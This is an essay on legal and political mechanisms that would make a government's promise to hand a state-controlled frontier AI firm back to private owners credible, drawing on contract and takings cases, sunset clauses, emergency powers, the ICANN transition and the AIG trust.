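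Souter would have denied the defense whenever a law has the substantial effect of freeing the government from its own contracts. The 1989 reform failed that test, since members of Congress had openly debated whether they were reneging on deals with the thrifts. Only three justices signed that part of the opinion, but four agreed that, regardless of the law's effect, the defense fails if the contract itself puts the risk of a new law on the government.

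A later Congress that wanted to keep an AI firm would therefore be wiser to ban all private companies from holding the weights of models above some level of capability than to pass a law about that firm. The ban would look like a general safety measure, and might well be one, but it would also make returning the weights illegal. A contract that covered changes in the law should survive the ban, but one that didn't might not.

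A general law can also reduce the damages a government owes for breaking a promise. In 1933 Congress cancelled promises to repay debts in gold, including those in the government's own bonds. In *Perry v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court held that Congress had no right to repudiate its own bonds, but it awarded the bondholder nothing extra. Congress had already restricted private dealings in gold, so the Court found that he had shown no loss from being paid in paper dollars. The owners of an AI firm could likewise win their case and recover little. If Congress had banned the private sale of frontier models, a court might put a very low value on the firm the government had failed to return.

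Courts tend to give legislatures more freedom to alter contracts in an emergency. During the Depression, Minnesota let judges give homeowners extra time to buy back houses that lenders had sold in foreclosure. One couple, the Blaisdells, had until May 1935, provided they paid $40 a month. The lender objected that the extension violated its contract. The Contract Clause seems to have been written to stop this kind of debt relief, but in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934) the Supreme Court upheld the law five to four, stressing that it was temporary, reasonable and a response to a real emergency.

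*Blaisdell* concerned private mortgages, and the Court has since reviewed states' changes to their own contracts more strictly, because the states have an interest in the outcome. But a government that kept an AI firm for another year during a crisis, and paid rent for it, could make a similar argument.

### Payment instead of performance

If the government refuses to hand over the firm, the owners are unlikely to get a court order forcing it to leave for breach of contract. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears large contract suits against the United States, mostly awards money, and other federal courts have generally refused to issue orders that the Court of Federal Claims can't. When a new law forbids what the contract requires, courts would rather award damages than tell officials to break the law.

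Courts do order officials to return property they hold without legal authority. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, and returned them promptly after the Supreme Court ruled that no law allowed the seizure. So a firm's owners are better off if the state's authority to run it has lapsed than if the state still has that authority but has broken a contract.

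The Constitution's Takings Clause protects owners much as a contract does. The government may take private property for public use, but it must pay just compensation. A government cannot promise away this power. Vermont once gave a company the right to run a toll bridge for a century and later took the bridge for a public road. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1848 because the company had received payment. A government could likewise return an AI firm on the promised day and lawfully take it again the next day if it paid.

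Compensation usually means market value, but for a temporary takeover it can include more than rent. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court held in 1949 that the owner should also be compensated for the customers it had lost. An AI firm's customers could easily move to a rival during a two-year takeover, so this could be a large part of what the government owes.

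The clause could also limit how the state acquires the firm. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the law professor Ilya Somin's argument that Senator Sanders's plan to take half the stock of the largest AI companies would be a confiscation, whatever Congress called it. Half of OpenAI was worth $426 billion at its March 2026 valuation. If the courts accepted Somin's argument, the government would have to pay for any shares it took.

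Damages compensate the owners fairly well, but they do little for people who want the government to give up control for other reasons. Citizens who fear what a president could do with a frontier model have no contract to sue on. If the state keeps the firm and pays damages, these citizens are left with the government control they feared, and their taxes help pay the damages.

### A claim near a trillion dollars

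OpenAI's reported valuation passed $1 trillion in 2026, and courts have little experience with sums that large. The United States pays most awards against it from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation, so Congress doesn't have to vote on each lawsuit. The fund paid about $60 billion in 113,969 payments between 2008 and 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Judgment Fund Fact Sheet* (2026). An award of $1 trillion would be nearly 17 times that total.

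The claim would probably be smaller, because owners can recover only what the breach cost them. Suppose a firm is worth $1 trillion on the handover date and the government's refusal to leave costs its owners a fifth of that, or $200 billion. If they do about as well as Glendale, which 15 years after the breach won 38% of the $1 billion it had asked for, they would receive $76 billion after 15 years. Courts add no interest for the wait unless a contract or statute provides for it. If the government discounts future payments at 5% a year, that award is equivalent to about $37 billion on the handover date.

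In the previous section's worked example, keeping control was worth $30 billion to the government in calm times and at least $60 billion in a crisis. A lawsuit on Glendale's terms would therefore be just enough to make the government give up control in calm times, but never enough in a crisis.

A contract that fixed the damages at $200 billion in advance and made them due at once would raise the chance of a handover in the same example from 75% to 92.5%. Courts enforce such clauses if the sum is a reasonable forecast of the loss, but not if it looks like a penalty. This limits how far owners can raise K by contract, because they can ask only for roughly what they stand to lose, which may be much less than the government stands to gain.

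The government would also have to pay what a court awarded. The Judgment Fund rests on a statute, which a later Congress could amend to exclude one enormous award. The owners would then have to wait for Congress to appropriate the money, as claimants generally did before the fund existed. Courts can't make the Treasury pay money that Congress has not appropriated. But refusing to pay a final judgment would look a lot like a default, and the government owes around $30 trillion to the public. If lenders asked for an extra tenth of a percentage point in interest, the government would eventually pay about $30 billion more a year.

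### Should legislatures be able to bind their successors?

Some scholars think the rule against entrenchment is a mistake. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that nothing in the Constitution supports it and that Congress should be free to bind later Congresses. They describe an entrenching statute as having two parts. One sets a policy, such as selling the state's shares by a certain date. The other sets how lawmakers may repeal that policy, perhaps only by a two-thirds vote.

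One objection is that a later majority could repeal R first and then P. Posner and Vermeule reply that the statute can contain a rule, R*, that protects both P and itself. Britain's 2011 act had no such rule. Even with R*, a later Congress might leave P in place and defeat its purpose by other means. If P bans bicycles from a park, Congress could redefine most bicycles as something else. Posner and Vermeule are not very worried about this, because courts routinely deal with evasion of ordinary laws. Such evasion is more worrying when P concerns an AI firm, because Congress could sell every share, as P requires, and also pass a licensing law that leaves officials in charge of each new model.

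Their main argument for letting a legislature bind later ones is that it makes commitments credible. Lenders, for example, might accept a lower interest rate if a later government couldn't easily repudiate the debt. They also point out that government contracts already bind later legislatures, which must pay to escape them, and ask why it would be wrong to require a two-thirds majority if that is acceptable.

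Critics of entrenchment make several arguments. Julian Eule saw legislators as agents whom voters hire for a limited term, with no authority beyond it. Michael Klarman objected that present majorities should rule themselves. *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky 2003) replies directly to Posner and Vermeule and defends the traditional rule. Other scholars have argued that the Constitution's original meaning forbids entrenchment. Posner and Vermeule think that most of these objections would also count against having a constitution, since it too stops present majorities from doing what they want.

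The critics seem right that a constitutional amendment needs broad support before it binds anyone, whereas an entrenching statute would let 51 senators impose a rule that 66 could not undo. A party that expected to lose the next election could use such a statute to keep an AI firm under state control just as easily as to guarantee its return.

The dispute has limited practical importance for the owners of an AI firm. Courts still treat the rule against entrenchment as settled, and Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether judges should enforce an entrenched statute. Their best example of entrenchment that worked was the Senate's requirement of 60 votes to end a debate, which the Senate's own rules protected from change by a simple majority. In 2013, eleven years after they wrote, a simple majority of senators reinterpreted that requirement so that it no longer covered most nominations.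 Another majority did the same for Supreme Court nominees in 2017.

Congress has already used a milder device in the National Emergencies Act, which provides that a later law overrides it only if that law refers to the act and declares the override. Congress can still repeal the act by a simple majority, but not by accident or implication. If a handover statute had such a clause, members of Congress who wanted the government to keep control of an AI firm would have to put their names to a bill that openly broke the promise.

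### Treaties and constitutional amendments

The government could also make its promise in a treaty with other countries, but in American courts a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1889 to Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese laborer who had left California to visit home with a certificate entitling him to return. Congress cancelled all such certificates while he was sailing back. Treaties with China protected his right to come and go, but the Court upheld the new law and he could not land.

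An even more explicit promise failed in 1903. A treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche tribes required the consent of three-quarters of the adult men before the tribes gave up more land. Congress opened the land to settlers without valid consent, and the Court declined to interfere. As Posner and Vermeule note, Congress can't cancel a treaty's effect in international law, so the United States still owes the other country what it promised. That obligation gives the United States more reason to keep its promise only if some foreign government cares whether an American AI firm returns to private hands, for example because its citizens own shares.

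A constitutional amendment would bind Congress, but it needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses and then three-quarters of the states, currently 38. The states can act quickly when nearly everyone agrees, as in 1971, when they took about 100 days to ratify the amendment that lowered the voting age to 18. But it is hard to imagine 38 states approving an amendment about the ownership of one company in the middle of an emergency. Amendments can also be repealed, as Prohibition was after less than 14 years.

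### Commitments that last without an enforcer

A constitution is itself a promise that a government could break, because courts have no army to make a president or Congress obey them. In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), the law professor Daryl Levinson argued that constitutional arrangements last largely for the same reasons as other political arrangements. People build their plans and careers around them, and groups that lose under a rule now may want its protection later. Eventually, so many people depend on an arrangement that changing it would be more trouble than putting up with it.

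Politicians can create that kind of support on purpose. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, which makes a law legally harder to change, from functional entrenchment, which changes who has political power or what they want. Franklin Roosevelt is said to have presented Social Security as a pension to build such support, although it was a tax that paid for benefits. Workers came to believe they had earned their payments, and later politicians have been afraid to cut them.

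A promise to hand an AI firm back to a few founders and investment funds would have few such defenders. The government could add more by putting some of the shares due for return into the retirement accounts of millions of voters and agreeing to owe each account holder a fixed sum if it missed the handover date. Courts can award damages for a breach more easily than they can prevent one, and Congress would find it harder to withhold the money from millions of voters than from a handful of billionaires.

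## Automatic expiry and the effect of the default

A sunset clause doesn't violate the rule against entrenchment because it doesn't restrict what later lawmakers can do. Suppose Congress authorizes the government to run an AI firm for two years, after which the authority ends. The next Congress can extend it by a simple majority, but only by passing a bill that the president signs. The clause changes only the default, meaning what happens if nobody acts. The people who want control to continue then have to pass a law, instead of the people who want it to end.

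Expiry also helps the owners in court. Once the government's authority has lapsed, it has no legal right to keep the firm, and a judge can order it to leave, as happened when President Truman seized the steel mills without authority. Lawmakers in a hurry may leave out an expiry clause, as Parliament did in Britain's 2025 steel law, so drafting one before an emergency is safer.

### The arithmetic of the default

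An American bill normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. (Two-thirds of both houses can override a veto, but that is rare enough to ignore here.) Suppose that on the handover date each of the three independently favors continued control with probability 0.7.

If the law has no expiry date, control ends only if all three agree to end it:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

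If the law expires, control ends unless all three agree to extend it:

1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.657, or 65.7%.

The three hold the same opinions in both cases, yet control is about 24 times more likely to end under the second law.

A crisis removes much of this advantage. If it raises each probability to 0.95, an extension succeeds 86% of the time, so control ends only 14% of the time. With a 25% chance of a crisis on the handover date, as in the earlier example, the overall chance that control ends is about 53%.

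Real votes are not independent, because members of the same party tend to vote together and with their president, and they all follow the same news. Suppose that half the time the House, Senate and president decide as a single bloc, which favors control with probability 0.7, and that the other half they decide separately. The advantage of expiry is then half as large as it would be if they always decided separately, and it disappears if they always decide as a bloc.

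| How the House, Senate and president decide | Control ends without expiry | Control ends with expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Calm times, always separately | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| Calm times, as a bloc half the time | 16.4% | 47.9% |
| Calm times, always as a bloc | 30% | 30% |
| Crisis, always separately | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| Crisis, always as a bloc | 5% | 5% |

The last row is probably the most realistic for a severe crisis, when dissent is unpopular. A sunset clause therefore helps most when the government is divided and conditions are calm.

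Congress's procedures make expiry somewhat stronger than these figures suggest. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so 41 senators can usually stop an extension. The House, Senate and president must also agree on the same text. Even if all three want to keep some control over an AI firm, that control might lapse because they can't agree on how much to keep.

### Bargaining under a threatened lapse

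A harsh default can help the people it seems to hurt. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed why in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, one side makes a single proposal, and the other must accept it or get the "reversion," the outcome that follows if the proposal fails. Their best-known application was to Oregon school budgets. If voters rejected a budget, spending fell back to a level set by an old formula, which in some districts was too low to keep the schools open. School boards could use that prospect to win bigger budgets than the typical voter wanted.

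Suppose the member of Congress with the deciding vote would ideally choose a level m of state control, and that the reversion r is lower than m. If this member dislikes too much control as strongly as too little, the member will accept any proposal up to

m + (m − r) = 2m − r.

Suppose state control of an AI firm is measured from 0 to 100 and the deciding member prefers 40, which might mean safety tests and a veto over dangerous releases. If a lapse would end all control (r = 0), congressional leaders who want as much control as possible can get 80. If a lapse would leave the testing rules in place (r = 30), they can get only 50. With no expiry date, control stays at 100. Expiry therefore reduces control in both cases, but a clause that ends all control can lead to a much stronger extension than one that leaves some rules in place. This result depends on leaders being able to prevent amendments.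 If members can change the bill, the deciding member will get 40.

Congress faced a real case of this in 2026 with section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the electronic communications of foreigners outside the country without a separate warrant for each one. Michigan Public (2026) reported the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected this way. In April, House leaders failed to pass either a five-year or an 18-month renewal, and Congress passed two short extensions instead. The second passed the House 261 to 111 and moved the expiry date to June 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

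Supporters of the program warned that surveillance would "go dark" if the law lapsed. The Brennan Center, which wanted reforms, called this a myth in *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* and complained that leaders kept offering bills that nobody could amend. The special court that oversees the program had already approved another year of surveillance, and its approval remained valid without the statute. On June 11 the House voted down another extension, and the next day section 702 lapsed for the first time since Congress enacted it in 2008, as EPIC had expected in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

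The House vote fits Romer and Rosenthal's model well. A lapse would change little before March 2027, so leaders could not use the threat of one to pressure members into voting for a bill they disliked. Some members surely had other reasons to vote no.

Officials who want to keep an AI firm can similarly warn that if government control lapses, nobody will be guarding the world's most dangerous model the next morning. That argument will be powerful if it is true. The original law could weaken it by requiring the firm to have approved security in place months before the handover, and by keeping ordinary safety rules in force afterward.

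### Emergencies that the president renews alone

The effect of a sunset clause depends heavily on who can renew the power. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president alone can renew an emergency. It ends on its anniversary unless, in the previous 90 days, the president notifies Congress and publishes a notice that it will continue. On the figures above, such a power would end 30% of the time in calm years, compared with 65.7% if the House and Senate also had to agree to renew it.

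In practice, presidents often renew national emergencies rather than let them expire. Roughly 50 are in force. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, ten days after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, and his successors have kept it going for 47 years. Renewal takes a short notice that staff can copy from the year before, and it attracts little attention. A president who let an emergency lapse would lose the powers that came with it, such as the power to impose sanctions, and might look weak.

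The 1976 act let the House and Senate end an emergency without the president's signature, by passing a concurrent resolution. But the Supreme Court ruled out that kind of device in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the House passed a resolution overruling an immigration judge's decision to let him remain in the United States. The Court held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.

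In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act so that ending an emergency takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If each house and the president independently want to end an emergency with probability 0.3, requiring the president's agreement cuts the chance of success from 9% to 2.7%. The true figure is probably lower, because the president has often declared the emergency or just renewed it. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress overrode neither veto. Congress has ended only one emergency by joint resolution, the one over Covid-19, in April 2023, when President Biden was already planning to end it a month later.

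A president can also declare an emergency to replace a power that Congress has let expire. The Export Administration Act, the main law on exports of sensitive technology, lapsed in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared an emergency and used it to keep the same export controls in force. He and his successors renewed that emergency every August until Congress passed a permanent export control law in 2018, so the controls continued for 17 years without the congressional approval they were supposed to need.

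This matters for AI because export controls took two Anthropic models out of public use in June 2026. If a law on state control of an AI firm expires but the president can get the same result by declaring an emergency, the expiry date has little effect. The law would have to explicitly prohibit using any emergency power to control the firm after that date. A later Congress could repeal that restriction, but the president could not do so alone.

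### Seventy-six years of the Defense Production Act

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the act has had a sunset clause since 1950, and Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals. If each renewal had independently had a 90% chance of success, the chance of 53 in a row would be about 1 in 270. Renewal has been much closer to automatic than a 90% chance would suggest, although Congress has twice missed the deadline and revived the act later.

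The clause did end some of the strongest powers in the act. The original law let the president requisition property, fix prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer credit and real estate loans. Taxpayers for Common Sense explains that Congress let all of these expire at the first renewal in 1953, when the Korean War was nearly over. This is an encouraging precedent for an AI firm, since the power to take private property lapsed as the emergency that justified it faded. The remaining powers were also useful in peacetime, and businesses and agencies built their routines around them.

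Renewal can also expand a power, because a deadline gives supporters as good a chance to widen it as it gives critics to narrow it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, some renewals of the act changed little except the expiry date, but others amended its substance. Congress has broadened the act's definition of "national defense" over the years.

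The act's recent history shows that a renewal may get little attention. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, when Congress failed to fund the government, and came back in November. Congress then moved the expiry date from January 30, 2026, to September 30. On September 1 the House approved a stopgap funding law that moved it again, to December 11. In the Congressional Record (2026), the extension is a single sentence between provisions on a food aid program and fees for regulating toxic chemicals. The stopgap passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). As of early December, the act was due to expire again within days.

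Anyone in Congress who wanted the Defense Production Act to lapse would have had to vote against funding the whole government. This kind of bundling removes much of the difficulty that expiry is supposed to add to keeping a power, because supporters no longer need a majority for the power itself. They only need the people who write a large, urgent bill to include a one-line extension. A law on AI firms could require a separate vote on any extension, but a later Congress could ignore that requirement by passing a different kind of bill. The best protection may be political, because a one-line extension would be harder to hide if millions of people had been promised shares on the handover date.

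Congress could also renew the act for longer. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill, approved 41 to 0 in committee in April, that would extend the act to September 2031. The bill would let presidents compel companies to put government contracts first only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This seems to limit the law that Pentagon officials threatened to use against Anthropic early in 2026, but it might not restrain a determined president for long, because presidents can declare a national emergency alone.

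### What happens when a power does lapse

A lapse often stops new uses of a power while letting old ones continue. During the 2025 gap in the Defense Production Act, agencies could not sign new contracts that put them ahead of a company's other customers, but contracts they had already signed stayed in force. *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, says agencies could arguably place new orders under some of those contracts. Surveillance under Section 702 could also continue after a lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains that the court orders can run for up to a year after judges issue them. Once those orders expire, unless Congress has passed a new law, the government would have to use the older part of the surveillance act, which generally requires a separate court order for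 each target.

If orders can outlast the law they were made under, officials can prolong their control by issuing them just before the law expires. The court approved the current year of section 702 surveillance in March 2026, a month before the law was due to expire. Nothing suggests that the timing was a trick, because the approvals are annual. But if an official could sign a five-year order to an AI firm on the last day of a two-year law, the firm would stay under state control for five years after the law expired. The sunset clause should end every order and contract made under the law on the day the law ends.

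Sometimes a lapse does end a power. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, let investigators get secret court orders for business records. The National Security Agency used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls until Congress stopped that in 2015. The House passed a renewal a few days before the section was due to expire on March 15, 2020, but the Senate did not agree in time, and the section lapsed. In May the Senate passed its own version by 80 votes to 16. President Trump then threatened a veto, House leaders called off their vote, and the bill never became law.

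Majorities in both houses had voted to keep section 215, but it lapsed because the House, the Senate and the president never agreed on the same text. If the section had been permanent, the same disagreement would have left it in force. The government also needed section 215 less than it needed section 702. The phone records program was no longer running, investigators had subpoenas and other tools, and they could still use section 215 in investigations that had begun before the deadline. B, as defined earlier, was small by 2020, but it may be much larger for a frontier AI model when state control is due to end.

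Section 215 was one of 16 sections of the Patriot Act that Congress gave an expiry date in 2001. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent, leaving only Section 215 and one other with an expiry date. A sunset clause can also fail this way, because a later Congress can delete it when the issue is getting little attention, long before anyone has to defend an extension.

### How often sunset clauses end programs

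The broadest evidence comes from American state governments. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and within about five years 35 other states had followed. These laws gave state agencies an expiry date and required a review before lawmakers could renew them. Supporters hoped the laws would eliminate unneeded agencies. In *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990), Richard Kearney found that a dozen of the 36 states had repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time and mostly ended in renewal, though often with changes to how the agency worked.

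Texas has kept its system and supports it with a permanent commission and professional staff. In hundreds of reviews since 1977, it has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged about 50 others. Many of those it abolished were small, such as boards that licensed a single occupation. An agency with a large budget and powerful customers nearly always survives.

Federal programs can even outlive their legal authorization. Congress usually authorizes a program for a few years and funds it separately each year. It can legally keep funding the program after the authorization expires, because a spending law is itself a law. The Congressional Budget Office found that lawmakers had provided about $516 billion for 2024 to activities whose authorizations had expired. An expiry clause for state control of an AI firm should therefore end both the authority to run the firm and the authority to spend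 money on running it.

None of these studies gives a reliable estimate for an AI firm. State control of a frontier developer would be larger and more contested than a licensing board, which makes routine renewal less likely. But it would also have the features that tend to save programs, including a big budget and officials who depend on it.

### How the United States gave up the internet's root zone

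The closest American example of a technology handover by expiry involves the internet's address system. Computers use the list at the top of that system, called the root zone, to find the servers for every ending, such as .com, .org or .de. Whoever controls the list could in principle remove a whole country's web addresses from most of the internet. The US government had funded the system's early development, and the Commerce Department had final authority over changes to the list.

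In June 1998 the department published a policy statement promising to hand its role to a new private nonprofit. It hoped to finish before 2000, and by September 30, 2000, at the latest. The nonprofit, ICANN, was formed that autumn and took over the daily work under contract. But the department kept its power to approve changes after the deadline passed. In June 2005 it announced that it would maintain its "historic role" in authorizing them and gave no end date. Nobody could sue to enforce the 1998 promise because a policy statement is not a contract.

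The government changed course again in March 2014, when the department announced that it would give up its role if ICANN and its users produced an acceptable plan. The department would not accept a plan that put another government or an intergovernmental body in charge. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, which began in June 2013, had made foreign governments more hostile to US control of the internet. The contract was due to expire in September 2015, but the plan was not ready, so the department extended the contract by a year.

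Many Republicans in Congress opposed the handover, arguing that it would give authoritarian governments more influence over speech online. In the spending laws for 2015 and 2016, they barred the department from spending money to give up its role. The second ban ended with the fiscal year on September 30, 2016, the same day as the contract. Senator Ted Cruz tried and failed to add a new ban to the next funding law. Four states then sued to stop the handover, and on the last day a federal judge in Texas denied their request for an emergency order. The contract expired at midnight, 16 years after the original deadline for the handover.

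Expiry helped here because the opponents needed a new law or a court order and had only weeks to get one. If the contract had continued until the department cancelled it, another year's ban on spending money to leave might have been enough to keep the government in place.

Giving up this role was easier than giving up control of an AI firm would be, though. The department's role was largely clerical, and it gained little from keeping it. There was no emergency, and the organization taking over had already been doing the work for 18 years. Most importantly, the administration in office when the contract expired wanted to leave. The contract gave the department an option to extend it again, and Donald Trump's campaign had publicly opposed the handover in September 2016. If the contract had run for another six months, the new president could easily have extended it.

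The handover has also lasted. In 2018 the Commerce Department, by then under Trump, asked the public whether it should be "unwound," and then took no steps to do so. Government control was no longer the default, and people who wanted it back would have had to create it from nothing.

A related contract shows the effect of the opposite default. The department still has an agreement with Verisign, the company that runs .com, limiting what it can charge for .com addresses. Since 2018, the agreement has been set to renew automatically every six years unless the department gives notice that it wants to stop, and it renewed in 2024.

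### Sunset clauses in AI bills

At least one American bill on frontier AI has a sunset clause. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before releasing any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and violations would carry fines of at least $1 million a day. The program would end seven years after the bill became law unless Congress renewed it. The bill went to a committee and has not become law.

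The bill leaves renewal to Congress, which is the better choice based on the evidence from emergencies. But seven years is a long time in AI, and the bill prepares for a permanent successor from the start. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight, and then update it every year. The program would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization." Congress might replace the temporary program with a permanent one before the seven years ran out.

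The drafting also creates a smaller problem. The sunset clause ends "the program," but the ban on releasing a model without taking part in the program is in a different section with no end date. Read literally, the ban would forbid every new release after the program closed, because nobody could take part. A court would probably reject that reading, but a law that gave the government control over a firm should avoid the dispute by ending the duties on the same day as the program.

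The bigger gap is that the bill has no rule on returning or deleting model weights, either after a test or when the program ends. The secretary could demand the weights of any covered system, along with its code and training data. After seven years the department might hold dozens of frontier models, and it could keep them all even after its power to demand more expired. A better clause would require deletion by a fixed date and make it a crime to run a copy afterward. Outsiders would still have trouble proving that the department had complied, but an employee who knew of a hidden copy would have a clear violation to report.

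### Shares need a recipient

Shares are easier to trace than weights, but they don't disappear when a law expires. If Congress authorizes the Treasury to hold half of an AI firm for two years and provides nothing else, the Treasury will still own the stock when the two years end but will lack permission to keep it. Somebody has to decide who gets it and at what price. The former owners may have sold their claims or gone bankrupt, and others may have invested in the firm while the state was running it. If the state paid for the shares, it will want the money back, and the firm may be worth five times as much as before. Any dispute over these points would leave the stock with the Treasury.

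Land law has a model for automatic expiry. If an owner gives land to a town "so long as" it is used for a school, the land returns to the owner automatically when the school closes. If the owner instead gives it "on condition that" the town uses it for a school, the town usually keeps the land until the owner acts to reclaim it. The state's shares in an AI firm could follow the first pattern, with a named recipient and a price or formula written down on the day the state acquires them.

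The votes attached to the state's shares can expire even if the state keeps the shares. Some companies give their founders stock with ten votes a share, which turns into ordinary stock after a number of years set in the company charter. An AI firm's charter could likewise end the voting rights of the state's shares, and the veto of any golden share, on the handover date. The state would then have a reason to sell, since it would own shares in a firm it could no longer direct. Private shareholders would need the power to block changes to the charter, because a state with most of the votes could otherwise delete the provision before it took effect.

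Even with all this in place, the government would control the firm until the last day. A cabinet secretary who voted the state's shares could spend two years appointing loyal directors, moving research into classified programs and signing long contracts with the Pentagon. The owners would get their shares back on time, but the firm might no longer be able to operate without the government.

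## Independent trusts as holders of the state's shares

A government can keep its own officials from voting its shares by putting the shares in a trust. The trustees hold the legal title, so they vote the shares and sign any sale, but the money from the shares belongs to a beneficiary, here the Treasury. A cabinet secretary who wanted an AI firm to move its research into a classified program would have to persuade the trustees.

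The Pentagon already relies on this kind of separation. When a foreign company buys an American contractor that does classified work, it may have to hand its voting rights to government-approved trustees, who are American citizens with security clearances. The foreign owner collects the profits and keeps a say in a few major decisions, such as a merger, but it can't direct the work. The arrangement works because the government enforces it against the owner. When the government is the owner, the trustees have to resist its interference themselves, so it matters a great deal who can fire them.

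### The AIG trust agreement

The main American example of such a trust is the AIG Credit Facility Trust, which held shares in AIG, then the world's largest insurer. AIG was close to bankruptcy in September 2008 when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. In return, AIG had to issue stock carrying about 77.9% of the votes. The New York Fed supervises banks and helps carry out monetary policy, and it didn't want those jobs to conflict with controlling an insurer. It therefore created the trust in January 2009, with the Treasury as sole beneficiary. The New York Fed's *Statement Regarding Establishment of the AIG Credit Facility Trust* (2009) named three trustees, each of whom had chaired or run a large company: Jill Considine, Chester Feldberg and Douglas Foshee.

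The full agreement is an exhibit to AIG's *Form 8-K* (2009), a filing for investors. The trustees decided by majority and voted all the stock as one block. They could elect and remove AIG's directors, but they could not become directors or manage the company day-to-day. They also could not elect anyone who had been a senior employee of the Treasury or the New York Fed in the past year. If only two trustees were available and they disagreed, they had to follow the advice of AIG's independent directors.

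The New York Fed required the trustees in advance to support four changes to AIG's charter, including one that nearly quadrupled the number of common shares the company could issue. On everything else the trustees had full discretion, as long as they acted in good faith and in a way they reasonably believed was in, or not opposed to, the Treasury's best interests.

The removal clause was weaker protection than it looked. Two trustees could remove the third. The New York Fed could also, after consulting the Treasury, disqualify a trustee it "reasonably determined" was untrustworthy or derelict in their duties, and it then chose the replacement.

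With only three trustees, each replacement matters a lot. Suppose a trust must sell its shares on the handover date unless a majority of the trustees votes to delay. In a crisis, officials ask for a delay, and each trustee independently agrees with probability 0.3. The chance that at least two agree is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, or 21.6%.

If the government has replaced one trustee with a loyalist, it needs only one of the other two, and the chance of delay rises to

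1 − 0.7² = 0.51, or 51%.

With two loyalists, delay is certain.

The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors could end the AIG trust at any time by withdrawing the emergency authorization behind it, even though the trust agreement described the trust as irrevocable and let the parties amend the agreement only to fix defects or give the trustees more power.

The trustees had to write a plan for selling the stock at the best value. They were supposed to sell within a "reasonably practicable" time after AIG's credit line ended and the Treasury no longer held the separate preferred stock it had bought in the bank bailout. They had no fixed date for selling, and they needed the New York Fed's approval for every sale. The only firm limit was a standard legal clause that would have ended the trust 21 years after the death of the last of the trustees' descendants then alive, which could easily have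 been a century away.

The AIG trust agreement had a clause that would be worth copying for an AI firm. Each side agreed that money could not make up for a breach and that a federal court could order the other to carry out the agreement. As an earlier section explained, owners who sue the government over a contract can usually expect only damages. The clause gave the trustees a stronger remedy on paper, but AIG's other shareholders could not use it because the agreement gave no rights to outsiders.

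### Influence without votes

Critics attacked the trust in Congress within four months. At a hearing that the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform published as *AIG* (2009), Representative Darrell Issa called the trust "inherently unconstitutional" and unaccountable. He objected that the trustees served the Treasury instead of the taxpayers, and that they were immune from lawsuits as long as they acted in the Treasury's interest. J.W. Verret, a law professor who testified that day, criticized the same immunity. According to the Mercatus Center's *Flaws in the AIG Trust Agreement*, his testimony also covered a clause that let trustees keep for themselves any business opportunity they came across.

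AIG's trustees could not hold a significant financial interest in AIG, but the agreement did not bar them from investing in its competitors. The same terms would be more dangerous in an AI firm. A trustee who voted half of OpenAI's shares while owning stock in Anthropic would have a clear financial incentive to vote against OpenAI's interests.

Issa's complaint about accountability is harder to answer. The trust adds little if officials can fire the trustees, but if they can't, three unelected people control a company that matters to the whole country. AIG's trustees mostly avoided this problem by doing very little. They held more than three-quarters of the votes and could have replaced the board. Instead, days before the hearing, they wrote to the chief executive, Edward Liddy, urging him to get executive pay under control.

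Officials had plenty of influence over AIG without the trust's votes. The government chose Liddy to run the company in September 2008, four months before the trust existed. Liddy told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that staff and advisers from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve were working with AIG's offices every day. The Government Accountability Office's *Financial Crisis* (2011) found that the New York Fed had influenced what AIG told investors about its federal aid, although it did not dictate the disclosures. The New York Fed had this influence as AIG's lender, and the trust did not limit it. A government that put its AI shares in a trust could likewise keep pressing the firm through contracts, export controls and access to computing hardware.

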